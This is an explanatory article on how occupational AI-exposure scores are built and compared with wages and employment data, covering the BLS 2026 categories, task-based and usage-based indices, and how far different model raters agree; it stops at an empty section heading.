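# Matching occupational AI-exposure scores to wages, employment and other job data, and reading the correlations

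## What an occupational AI-exposure table contains

Each row of an occupational AI-exposure table is an occupation, such as web developers or roofers. One column gives the exposure score, which measures how far artificial intelligence (AI) could help with the occupation's tasks or how much people already use it for them. The score is usually a number but sometimes a category like "high". The other columns give outcomes such as the median wage, the number of workers, the unemployment rate or employment growth. Economists, government agencies and newspapers publish these tables, or correlations computed from them, mostly because they want to know how AI is affecting jobs.

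Here are two rows, with figures that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that counts jobs and wages, published in 2026:

| Occupation | SOC code | AI exposure | Jobs, 2025 | Median annual pay | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 43-4051 | Very high | 2,666,000 | $44,770 | −141,800 (−5%) |
| Web developers | 15-1254 | Very high | 87,400 | $92,650 | +3,300 (+4%) |

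The figures for jobs, pay and growth come from two Bureau of Labor Statistics career profiles, *Customer Service Representatives* and *Web Developers and Digital Designers*. The trade publication TechInformed reported the same exposure category for both occupations, but the Bureau expects one to shrink and the other to grow.

### The rows: occupations and their tasks

The codes in the second column belong to the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which federal agencies use to sort every US worker into one of 867 detailed occupations. These combine into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification*. The first two digits of a code give the major group, such as 43 for office and administrative support or 15 for computer and mathematical work. One major group is military, so tables of civilian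 jobs have 22.

The classification groups jobs by the work people do, regardless of their education or certificates. Looking up a job by its title instead of its duties can lead to the wrong row. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2018 SOC System* gives the example of a "painter", who may belong with fine artists (27-1013), construction painters (47-2141) or operators of coating and spraying machines (51-9124). Summaries sometimes pool rows. The web developer profile, for example, opens with 5 percent growth and median pay of $99,520, but those figures also cover web and digital interface designers, who have their own code.

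An SOC code comes with only a title and a short definition, which is too little to judge what AI could do in the job. Most makers of exposure scores therefore use O\*NET, the Department of Labor's database of what workers in each occupation do and what the work requires. It holds more than 19,000 task statements. According to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*, these are linked to about 2,000 detailed work activities and, at broader levels, to 325 intermediate and 41 general ones. The tasks are quite specific. For web and digital interface designers, O\*NET OnLine lists tasks such as writing supporting code for websites, choosing programming languages, and answering emails from users.

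O\*NET also divides some occupations more finely than SOC does, so anyone who joins it to wage or employment figures must average specialties back together and drop what does not match. It has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with data. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, linked O\*NET ratings and two exposure scores to government employment data, starting with 911 O\*NET occupations and ending with 754 rows, which still covered 92 percent of national employment. Two tables of "all US occupations" can therefore differ by a hundred rows or more.

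Scoring an occupation through its tasks treats a job as a bundle of tasks and assumes that technology acts on those tasks. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave this view its standard form in 2003, when they argued that computers take over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and make people more productive at problem-solving and complex communication. Because a machine can take over some of a job's tasks, speed up others and leave the rest unchanged, it makes sense to ask what share of an occupation's tasks AI can affect.

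Scores of this kind treat an occupation as a set of tasks. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who built the most widely used one, conceded that occupations may not break down entirely into tasks, in which case their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) quote the passage in *AI Exposure Scores* and argue that a list of tasks leaves out tacit knowledge, relationships and the order in which work gets done. Order matters because a slow step can hold up a fast one. If AI drafts a contract in a minute but the client still takes a week to approve it, a score that counts drafting as exposed correctly describes the task but is a poor guide to how many contracts the office can finish.

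Early scores rated whole occupations. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations and put about 47 percent of US jobs at high risk. Melanie Arntz and colleagues, who allowed for differences among jobs within an occupation, estimated 9 percent. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans later linked AI applications to the abilities each occupation requires. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues scored individual tasks by having human raters and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. By that test, 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half. The newest scores draw on logs of actual use. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes two, based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude.

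### Exposure, use, time saved and jobs lost

An exposure score indicates only whether AI could help with a task. For that to lead to job loss, somebody has to use the tool, the tool has to save time in practice, and an employer has to respond to the saving by cutting staff. Yu points out that neither of the two scores in that study measures whether employers have deployed AI or whether anyone has lost a job.

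Workers in more exposed occupations tend to use AI more, but occupations with the same exposure score can differ widely in how much they use it. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. About 12 percent used generative AI in their jobs, with national figures ranging from under 3 percent to about a quarter. Workers in more exposed occupations were much more likely to use it, and this link was stronger among graduates, in jobs with more abstract work, and where employees had a say in workplace decisions. In South Korea, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that use at work was 51.8 percent, and again higher in the more exposed occupations.

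It also matters which kind of AI a score covers. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, compared exposure scores with the share of workers in each occupation who report using generative AI. Exposure to older machine learning did not explain who uses the new tools, but the increase in exposure since then did, and it predicted use better than the level of exposure.

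Scores built from usage logs only partly close this gap. The logs record conversations, which researchers then match to tasks. A request to repair a web page matches a web developer's task whether a developer or a shop owner typed it. Each log also reflects the customers of only one product. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) adds that low use may only mean that organisations in a sector are slow to adopt AI, and so argues for keeping both kinds of score, one for what workers are doing with AI and one for what they could be doing.

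When a rater judges that a language model could halve the time for a task, nobody has timed a worker doing it. Studies of actual work have found real time savings but only small consequences so far. Henseke cites an experiment in which access to Microsoft's Copilot cut the time workers spent on email without changing the number or mix of their tasks. He also cites Danish research in which chatbot users put most of the time they saved into other work, with no visible effect on earnings or hours. In his own European data, he could detect no effect of AI use on whether workers reported gaining or losing tasks. Much of this evidence dates from around 2024, and the tools have improved a lot since. It therefore shows that AI can save workers time without changing their jobs much, but not that this is still true to the same degree.

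### The Bureau of Labor Statistics table of August 2026

The best-known table of this kind is now the one the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on August 27, 2026, with its job projections for 2025 to 2035. It rates the AI exposure of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains the method, which combines five existing scores. Three are theoretical: the ability-based score of Felten and colleagues, the task-based score of Eloundou and colleagues, and a score by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues that applies the Eloundou test with a different model as the rater. The other two are based on usage, one of Claude and one of Copilot.

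Since the five scores run on different scales, the agency first turned each into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. A hypothetical occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.82, 0.90 and 0.95 and usage ranks of 0.70 and 0.80 would have medians of 0.90 and 0.75. A clustering algorithm then assigned the categories by grouping occupations with similar pairs of medians. Where an occupation lacked a score, the agency estimated the rank from the occupation's other scores and its major group, as it did for 211 of the 4,155 combinations of occupation and score, about 5 percent.

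The categories come from percentile ranks, so "very high" means high compared with other occupations, and a "low" occupation may still have a good deal of work that AI can do. If AI improved enough to double all five scores for every occupation, the categories would not change. The three theoretical scores are based on AI as it stood no later than mid-2023.

The agency warns that an exposure category does not forecast employment or wages, or estimate how likely an occupation is to adopt AI, how many workers AI will replace or how productive workers will become. The category also does not separate automation, where AI does the task, from augmentation, where AI helps a person do it.

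The agency's own projections support the warnings. Of the 206 occupations in the top category, more than 100 have median pay of $75,000 or more and are projected to keep growing to 2035, according to The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026). Web developers are in this group, while customer service representatives are not. Each occupation takes up one row in the table, although there are thirty times as many customer service representatives as web developers. Exposure scores also leave out the factors that make equally exposed jobs diverge, such as whether demand grows when the work gets cheaper.

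The growth column also needs care because it holds projections, not counts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, and the agency concedes that if progress were much faster, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that staff used exposure estimates to decide which occupations to research for possible adjustments. Slides by the Bureau show that staff first used Felten's scores and later Eloundou's. Two of the five measures behind the exposure categories have therefore also influenced the projections. If exposed occupations have lower projected growth, some of that correlation may reflect the agency's own judgement.

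### Description, prediction and cause

People bring three different questions to such a table, and it is easy to slide from one to the next without noticing.

The first question is descriptive: which jobs are exposed? The table answers this directly if the score is sound. Nobody can observe exposure itself, so *Who Counts as Exposed?* insists that researchers must show that a score is sound rather than assume it. Descriptive findings can be interesting in their own right. Yu found that the more exposed occupations tend to involve less repetitive, dirty or dangerous work. This describes jobs as they are now and implies nothing about their future.

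A second reader wants to predict whether an occupation with a high score today will later shrink or pay less. This requires outcomes from after the score was made, or at least from a period when AI could have mattered, and recent attempts point in different directions. In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, written for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) compared US employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. Estimated employment fell by about 2.6 percent in occupations with a score of zero and rose by 9.3 percent at a score of 3.5, with nearly all of that rise among men.

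Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) gives the opposite impression. It reports that employment in 18 occupations flagged as exposed, with about 10 million jobs between them, fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025 while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. A fall of 0.2 percent is about 20,000 jobs. Yet customer service representatives, who led the losses, were down by 130,180 according to the Daily Herald, so the other 17 occupations must together have gained roughly 110,000. The small net fall is what remains of large movements in both directions. Secretaries and assistants other than medical, legal and executive ones lost a further 31,030 jobs, the Daily Herald reports, while Bloomberg Tax describes medical secretaries and assistants, also in the group, as fast-growing. (The one-year loss among customer service representatives nearly equals the 141,800 that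 the agency projects for them for the whole decade after 2025, though the two figures come from different programmes.)

The third question is whether AI caused the outcome. Answering it requires knowing what would have happened to customer service jobs without AI, and no column contains that. Even a reliable prediction would not establish cause, because an occupation exposed to AI may be losing jobs for some older reason. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* concludes that most studies linking exposure to employment cannot isolate AI from everything else going on in the economy. It gives the example of a much-discussed paper on young workers in exposed occupations, which was revised in February 2026 to state that the declines before 2024 were probably due to general economic conditions.

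## Building an exposure score from task descriptions

The best-known exposure score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, and economists were still using its ratings in employment studies in 2026. The score averages raters' judgements of an occupation's tasks. The arithmetic is simple enough for a spreadsheet, but almost every step involves a choice, and some choices change the result a great deal.

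### From a task list to labels

The tasks and detailed work activities came from O\*NET, which links many of the tasks to activities. An activity is more general than a task, and several occupations can share the same activity. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cage worker who cashes checks for patrons and an online merchant who emails customers to confirm their orders. AI can help the merchant with this work more than it can help the cage worker.

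For each item, a rater had to decide whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs by at least half, at equal quality. Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The raters were to imagine a model like those in ChatGPT at the time, with an input limit of 2,000 words and no access to recent facts. They then chose one of four labels:

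| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E0 | A language model cannot halve the time, or can do so only at lower quality |
| E1 | A language model alone can halve the time |
| E2 | A language model alone cannot, but additional software built on top of one could |
| E3 | A language model could halve the time if it could also work with images |

E3 existed mainly to make the raters' work easier, and Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in all their analyses.

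The test has a sharp cutoff. If a model cuts a one-hour task to 35 minutes, the task is E0, the same label as a task the model can't speed up at all. If the model cuts it to 29 minutes, or to a few seconds, the task is E1. Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They set it high partly because they expected real savings to fall short of what raters imagined. In their own trial labelling, the threshold corresponded closely to whether a model could do the core of a task.

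One of the two sets of raters was human. It consisted of the researchers and of contractors who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. The researchers labelled the activities that clearly need physical effort or dexterity, and the contractors labelled the remaining activities and a subset of the tasks. The human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. For most activities, they also did not know which occupation they were rating, so they could not tell whether an activity belonged to the cage worker or the online merchant.

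GPT-4 also labelled every pair of occupation and task, using a slightly reworded version of the human raters' instructions. Its labels change with the wording and order of the instructions. Eloundou and colleagues treat the human ratings as their main results, but they don't claim that either set is the truth.

### From labels to a score

Averaging the labels means turning them into numbers. E1 counts as 1 and E0 as 0. It is less obvious what to do with E2 and E3, where a language model would help enough only after somebody adds something to it. Call the credit for those tasks delta (δ), a number from 0 to 1. An occupation's score is then

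score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s is 1, δ or 0, depending on the task's label, and w is the task's weight within the occupation. The weights add up to 1.

Eloundou and colleagues calculated three versions of the score. Alpha sets δ to 0, so it counts only what a language model can do by itself. Beta sets δ to 0.5, because the researchers reasoned that the extra software takes further investment, and zeta sets it to 1. Most people now mean beta when they refer to "the Eloundou score". The researchers usually gave tasks that O\*NET marks as core to an occupation twice the weight of supplemental ones, but for some results they weighted all tasks equally.

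Take an invented job, an assistant in an office that rents out apartments, with five tasks:

| Task | Label | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Write apartment descriptions for the website | E1 | 10% |
| Answer enquiries by email | E1 | 10% |
| Update tenants' records in the office database | E2 | 20% |
| Show apartments to visitors | E0 | 40% |
| Inspect apartments for damage | E0 | 20% |

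If every task has a weight of 0.2, the score is (1 + 1 + δ + 0 + 0) ÷ 5. With time shares as weights, it is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2δ. And if O\*NET marked the two writing tasks as supplemental and the other three as core, it would be (1 + 1 + 2δ) ÷ 8. The results are:

| Weights | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Core tasks count double | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Time shares | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

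The score ranges from 0.20 to 0.60 across the nine cells, although the job and its labels are the same in each. Many studies then count the workers in occupations that score above 0.5. This job scores above 0.5 in only one cell. It scores exactly 0.5 in two others, where whether its workers are counted depends on whether the study's cutoff is "above 0.5" or "at least 0.5".

The choice of δ matters just as much in the real data. By the human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 on alpha, 0.30 on beta and 0.46 on zeta. The often-quoted finding that 19 percent of US workers have at least half of their tasks exposed uses beta. The share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed is 3 percent if only E1 tasks count, and up to 49 percent if E2 and E3 count in full. The version that *Science* published in 2024, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, gives only the two ends of the range.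 Roughly 1.8 percent of jobs have more than half of their tasks exposed to language models with simple interfaces, and just over 46 percent do when current and likely future software counts as well.

Survey researchers have the highest beta score by human ratings with equal weights (84 percent), followed by writers and authors, interpreters and translators, public relations specialists, and animal scientists (78 percent). Across occupations, scores rose with the importance of programming and writing to the job and fell with the importance of science and critical thinking. This pattern reflects raters' judgments of the models of early 2023, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for current ones.

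### How much each task should weigh

Weighting all tasks equally produces some odd rankings. Eloundou and colleagues mention that barbers came out as fairly exposed, presumably because cutting hair counted no more than booking an appointment. When they weighted tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings instead, their overall findings changed little, but that does not show that the score for any single occupation is reliable.

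Time would be the natural weight, but O\*NET does not record how long tasks take. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate time shares from O\*NET's survey, which asks workers whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it, on a seven-step scale. They convert each step to a number of occurrences per year, from 1 for the lowest step to 260 for daily tasks and 2,080 for tasks done hourly or more often. For each task, they average these numbers over the workers in the occupation, counting zero for those who never do it, and divide by the total for all the occupation's tasks.

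This method assumes that every occurrence of every task in an occupation takes equally long. In an eight-hour day, an hourly task therefore gets eight times the weight of a daily one, even if the hourly task is a two-minute phone call and the daily one is a three-hour inspection. The calls would then take 16 minutes a day and the inspection 180. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that they may underweight rare, long stretches of work. They argue that frequency alone is still very informative because it differs between tasks by a factor of more than a thousand. That is plausible on average but much less safe for a particular occupation.

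The median occupation has 19 tasks, so under equal weights any three would make up about 16 percent of the job. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that the top three tasks account for about 31 percent of the work on average. A time-weighted score can therefore depend on how a rater labelled two or three task descriptions in O\*NET.

Adding up exposure across the whole economy involves a similar choice. Bouquet and Sheffi find that tasks that software built on language models could speed up account for about 42 percent of employment but 52 percent of the wage bill. Either figure could be reported as the exposed share of the economy.

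### How much credit to give software that nobody has built yet

In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026), Luca Mouchel, Pierre Bouquet and Yossi Sheffi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how much these choices matter by building a new index and recomputing it under different assumptions. They had seven language models label all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in a recent version of O\*NET. The models came from six developers, and anyone can download them, so other researchers can repeat the exercise.

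The four labels and the halving test stayed the same, but the imagined AI system was from 2026. It can browse the web, fill in forms and work in a person's email, documents and spreadsheets, but it has no custom connection to a company's internal systems. Each model labelled every task twice, once with a package of background material and once without. The researchers combined the seven answers using both a plain average and a weighted average fitted to data on how people use Claude. They compared the resulting four versions of the index with one another and with GPT-4's ratings from 2023. For the new index, they used Bouquet and Sheffi's task shares as weights.

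They also recomputed the results for different values of δ. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5. Both versions of the new index in it include the background material.

| δ | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | New index, plain average | New index, calibrated to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
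| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the same task labels, changing δ moves the number of exposed workers under the 2023 ratings from 5.5 million, about 4 percent of the total, to 74.1 million, about 57 percent. Under the calibrated index, the number goes from 8.6 million to 45.0 million. This range is narrower because δ affects fewer tasks. GPT-4 put 41 percent of tasks in E2 or E3 in 2023, while the seven newer models put 12 to 24 percent there when they had the background material.

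The calibrated index has more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings when δ is 0.25 or less, and fewer when δ is 0.5 or more. By choosing δ, a writer could therefore use the same labels to claim that exposure has grown since 2023 or that it has shrunk.

Part of the swing comes from counting workers above a cutoff. The employment-weighted average score rises steadily with δ, from 0.15 to 0.56 under the 2023 ratings, or about 0.10 for every 0.25 increase in δ. But the number of workers above 0.5 more than triples between δ = 0.25 and δ = 0.5, because large occupations that were just under the cutoff cross it. Having so many workers near the cutoff probably also helps explain why the 36.2 million workers at δ = 0.5 are 27.7 percent of the total, while Eloundou and colleagues reported 19 percent for beta. The 27.7 percent figure is based on GPT-4's ratings, which gave the average occupation a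 score of 0.34, compared with 0.30 from the human raters.

The order of occupations is more stable than the counts, but how stable depends on δ. At δ = 0.5 or above, the rankings under the calibrated index and the 2023 ratings have a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. At δ = 0, the correlation is 0.54.

The choice of δ depends on what the index is for, as Mouchel and colleagues argue. A government planning ten years of retraining has good reason to count software that will probably arrive, while an economist trying to explain last year's layoffs does not. Mouchel and colleagues also conclude that no data can settle the choice, but data can settle part of it by showing which of the missing software now exists. Of the tasks that GPT-4 labelled E2 in 2023, 18 percent are E1 under the calibrated index. One is the market research analyst's task of gathering data on competitors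 and their prices, which an AI agent can now do with a web browser. A table that still uses the 2023 ratings gives such a task half credit, as if the tool did not yet exist. Another 41 percent of the old E2 tasks have dropped to E0, including the lawyer's task of presenting cases to judges and juries, for which the new raters did not think extra software would halve the time.

### What background evidence and usage data change

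A language model given only a task description can answer only from associations it learned in training. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi argue in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that this is a poor basis for measurement. They want exposure labels that others can reproduce, that rest on outside evidence, and whose reasoning can be inspected.

For each task in the November index, the model receives as background up to five passages from a collection of 53,526 news articles and research abstracts, most of them about AI and work. It also receives six facts about working conditions in the occupation, such as how often the job involves face-to-face discussion. It must then split the task into two to five subtasks and choose the label that fits whatever takes up most of the time. One of the models labeled the sales manager's task of monitoring customer preferences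 E2, on the grounds that AI could collect survey data quickly but the slow part was bringing in data from the company's internal systems.

The rule about the slowest part addresses a weakness in the older labels. In 2023, GPT-4 labeled the flight attendant's task of announcing delays and descent preparations E1. A model can write the announcement, but a person still has to deliver it, and the task scores zero under the new index.

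Supplying this material lowered the scores a great deal. In the plain-average version, the mean task score fell from 0.465 to 0.311, and the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. In the calibrated version, 136 occupations with 19.8 million workers fell below the threshold, and none rose above it. The ranking of tasks improved little, if at all. Because the researchers added the passages, the working conditions and the subtask rule together, it is unclear which of them lowered the scores. The news articles come mostly from business and technology outlets, which write more about offices than about building sites. Mouchel and colleagues therefore warn that a low score for a physical job means there is little documented use of AI in it, not that the job is safe from change.

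Calibration weights the seven models so that their combined score comes as close as possible to a measure of how much people use Claude for each task. That measure is zero for 92 percent of tasks, so the closest fit favours whichever model gives the lowest scores. The model Qwen3 received 51 percent of the weight, and two of the seven received none. The combined score still could not match the usage measure, which averages 0.067, because the lowest-scoring model averages 0.205 and a weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest score in it.

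Calibration could therefore only lower the scores. With the background material included, it lowered the mean task score from 0.311 to 0.257 and the number of workers above 0.5 from 39.0 million to 30.1 million. It also shifted the distribution of exposure towards the better-paid knowledge work that Claude's users tend to do. Mouchel and colleagues publish the index with and without calibration and recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do. That seems right, since the usage data cover only one product's customers.

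Some individual occupations moved a long way between the 2023 ratings and the calibrated index:

| Occupation | 2023 ratings | Calibrated index |
|---|---|---|
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |

Most of these changes make sense. The change for court reporters is harder to accept, because software can already transcribe speech and the rubric allows the imagined AI system a microphone. The raters may also lean towards caution in general, as they are fairly small models (14 to 32 billion parameters) judging what much larger systems can do. The models, the rubric and the instructions all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the table cannot show how much of any difference comes from progress in AI.

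### Abilities, patents and usage logs

The AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) of Felten, Raj and Seamans is based on the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation, rather than on judgments of whether AI could halve the time for a task. It would link progress in translation software, for example, to the ability to understand written text, and through it to every occupation that needs that ability. The AIOE therefore measures how far AI's strengths overlap with the abilities a job requires, but doesn't estimate time saved. Two occupations that call for the same abilities get similar scores even if AI could do the daily tasks of only one of them.

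The AIOE also has no natural unit. In Eloundou and colleagues' data, it runs from 1.42 to 6.54, and an occupation at 4 is not "twice as exposed" as one at 2. Eloundou and colleagues tried to explain their own scores with eight earlier measures at once, and in most versions the AIOE added no detectable explanatory power to the other measures. They suggest this may be because their scores are built up from tasks and the AIOE is not.

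Michael Webb compared the text of patents with the text of task descriptions. An occupation scores high if its tasks resemble what patents describe, and there are separate scores for software, robots and AI. The scores capture what inventors are working on, which can be useful before there are products to study. But a patent doesn't show that the invention works or that any employer has bought it. The choice among the three scores also matters a great deal, because a warehouse job and an editing job can both be "highly exposed to technology" and have almost nothing in common. With the other measures held constant, an occupation that is 10 points higher on Webb's robot scale, which runs from 1 to 100, has a beta score about 0.04 lower.

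The newest of these constructions starts from what people do with a chatbot. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built observed exposure from Anthropic's records of Claude usage in August and November 2025. A task has to pass two filters. Its 2023 beta rating must be at least 0.5, which means that it was E1, E2 or E3, and work-related use of Claude for the task must show up at least 100 times, or in about 0.0025 percent of the traffic. A task that fails either filter gets 0. A task that passes gets

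value = 0.5 + 0.5 × (automated share of its usage)

Usage counts as automated when a person hands the task over to Claude rather than working through it with Claude's help. All requests through Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, also count as automated. The occupation's score is the average of its task values, weighted by Claude's estimates of how much time each task takes.

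In the invented apartment office example, if the logs contain 300 work conversations about writing apartment descriptions, 120 of them automated, plus 200 requests through the programming interface, then 320 of 500 uses count as automated. That share is 0.64, which gives the task a value of 0.82. If the email task appears often but always with a person working alongside the AI, it gets 0.5. If the database task appears 99 times, it gets 0. Showing and inspecting apartments are E0 tasks and get 0 however often they appear. With the same time shares as before, the office assistant's observed exposure is 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.13.

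Now suppose one more request about the database task arrives, bringing the total to 100, and all 100 came through the programming interface. The task passes the filter with a value of 1, and the job's score jumps from 0.13 to 0.33. That is above its beta score of 0.30, because the filter counts an E2 task as feasible instead of giving it half credit. Real occupations usually have more tasks, which makes such jumps smaller, but the threshold is still a weakness for jobs with only a few tasks that matter.

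Observed exposure is usually far lower than theoretical exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that a language model could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude covers 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed score of any occupation, 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. Some of the gap comes from tasks that look feasible but never appeared in the logs. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills. Eloundou and colleagues rate this task as fully exposed, but legal limits or the need for human checks might keep people from using a chatbot for it.

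The feasibility filter makes this score depend on the one from 2023. It discards the roughly 3 percent of Claude usage that falls on tasks with a beta rating of 0. If the 2023 raters wrongly rated a task 0, or if AI has since learned to do it, even heavy use of Claude for that task adds nothing to the score. Some of the agreement between the two scores therefore comes from how this one is built.

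Anthropic has also published a variant, in a report on its Economic Index, that accounts for how often Claude succeeds at a task and how important the task is within the job. By that measure, Claude can handle a large part of the work in occupations such as data entry keyer and database architect.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge making judgement calls throughout, such as how much use counts as significant and how much more automated use should count than assisted use. They recalculated the scores under many combinations of these choices and found that the ranking of occupations barely changed. That is reassuring for anyone who only needs the ranking, but it helps less with estimating how many workers are exposed. Under the 2023 ratings, that number could change by nearly 70 million while the labels stayed the same.

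## Checking a score before using it

Different weights can change an occupation's exposure score while its task labels stay the same. The labels may also be unreliable, and a score that suited the AI systems of 2023 may not suit those of 2026. Anyone comparing a score with wages or employment should therefore check whether different raters produce similar scores, whether the score fits what people do with AI, which people it reflects, and how old it is.

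### Do different raters agree?

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading AI models rate the same O\*NET tasks with the rubric that Eloundou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with the highest-scoring model as with the lowest-scoring one, and agreement between raters was as low as 57 percent.

Accounts of the paper for general readers describe these results differently. Some count four models because they add GPT-4, which made the 2023 ratings, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that AI could affect 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks, depending on the model. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin, gives the same figures as the share of occupations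 with high direct exposure. The figures make more sense as shares of the average job's tasks, because the paper applies the 3.6-fold spread to average exposure and 51 is about 3.6 times 14. The share of occupations rated "high risk" varied even more, from 3 to 51 percent.

Other researchers have found much closer agreement. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had several models rate about 19,000 tasks and found correlations above 0.8 between the reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, although the instructions to the models were completely different. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares ratings of 17,951 tasks by Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The Gemini and GPT ratings had a correlation of about 0.90 across tasks and 0.97 across occupations.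 (The figure for occupations is higher because averaging an occupation's tasks cancels some of the errors in individual ratings.)

Raters can agree on the order of occupations and still disagree about how exposed they are. Here are invented scores from a strict rater and a lenient one:

| Occupation | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Accountant | 0.20 | 0.70 |
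| Nurse | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Electrician | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The two raters rank the occupations in the same order, and their scores have a correlation of 0.99. But the lenient rater's average score is more than three times as high, and with a cutoff of 0.5, no occupations count as exposed under the strict rater and two do under the lenient one. Average scores also differed in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, though much less, at 29.0 with Gemini, 29.3 with GPT and 33.1 with GLM.

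Percentage agreement also falls when raters differ in strictness. If one rater marks 14 of 100 tasks as exposed and another marks 51, they must disagree on at least 37, so their agreement can't exceed 63 percent, even if they would rank all 100 tasks in the same order of exposure.

But strictness alone cannot explain the results Yin and colleagues got when they used the scores to study employment. Across counties, the estimated link between exposure and employment was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings, and positive but insignificant with another's. If one set of scores were a third of the other, its fitted line would be three times as steep but slope the same way. The change of sign means that the models also disagreed about which occupations are more exposed, or by how much. Northwestern University reports that the models' rankings "barely correlate". For example,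 Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

The positive estimate could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that AI exposure raised employment. IZA World of Labor overstates it by calling it a prediction of employment gains. The change of sign does show that a finding of job losses can depend on the choice of rater.

It isn't clear why the models disagree so much more in this study than in the others. One likely reason is the rubric. Under the 2023 rubric, the rater guesses how much time a language model would save, and a 2025 model may base its guess on a much more capable assistant than the one the rubric describes. Schaal instead asked about lasting features of a task, such as how much unwritten know-how it requires. Another reason is that a high correlation across all occupations is easy to get, since any sensible rater scores editors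 above roofers, and it can hide disagreement about office jobs. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), which found only moderate agreement between models on the level of exposure, reports that the tasks with the most disagreement were mostly administrative and clerical. Many of the occupations in the debate about AI and jobs consist of such tasks.

Two scores may also have a low correlation because they measure different things. The overall score in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which covers automation of all kinds, has a correlation of 0.54 with GPT-4's 2023 ratings across tasks and 0.41 across occupations. The part of the Atlas that concerns systems like language models has a correlation of 0.78 with the same ratings across occupations. The Atlas's measure of physical execution has a correlation of 0.72 with Webb's robot score, while its overall score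 has almost none.

Yin and colleagues recommend that every study using AI-generated scores report results from several models. Someone using a published score can do a smaller check by having two or three other models rate a few hundred of the same tasks, then comparing the averages and, separately, the order of the office occupations. If the study's conclusion is about employment, repeating the whole calculation with each rater's scores is a more informative test.

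### Does the score match what people do with AI?

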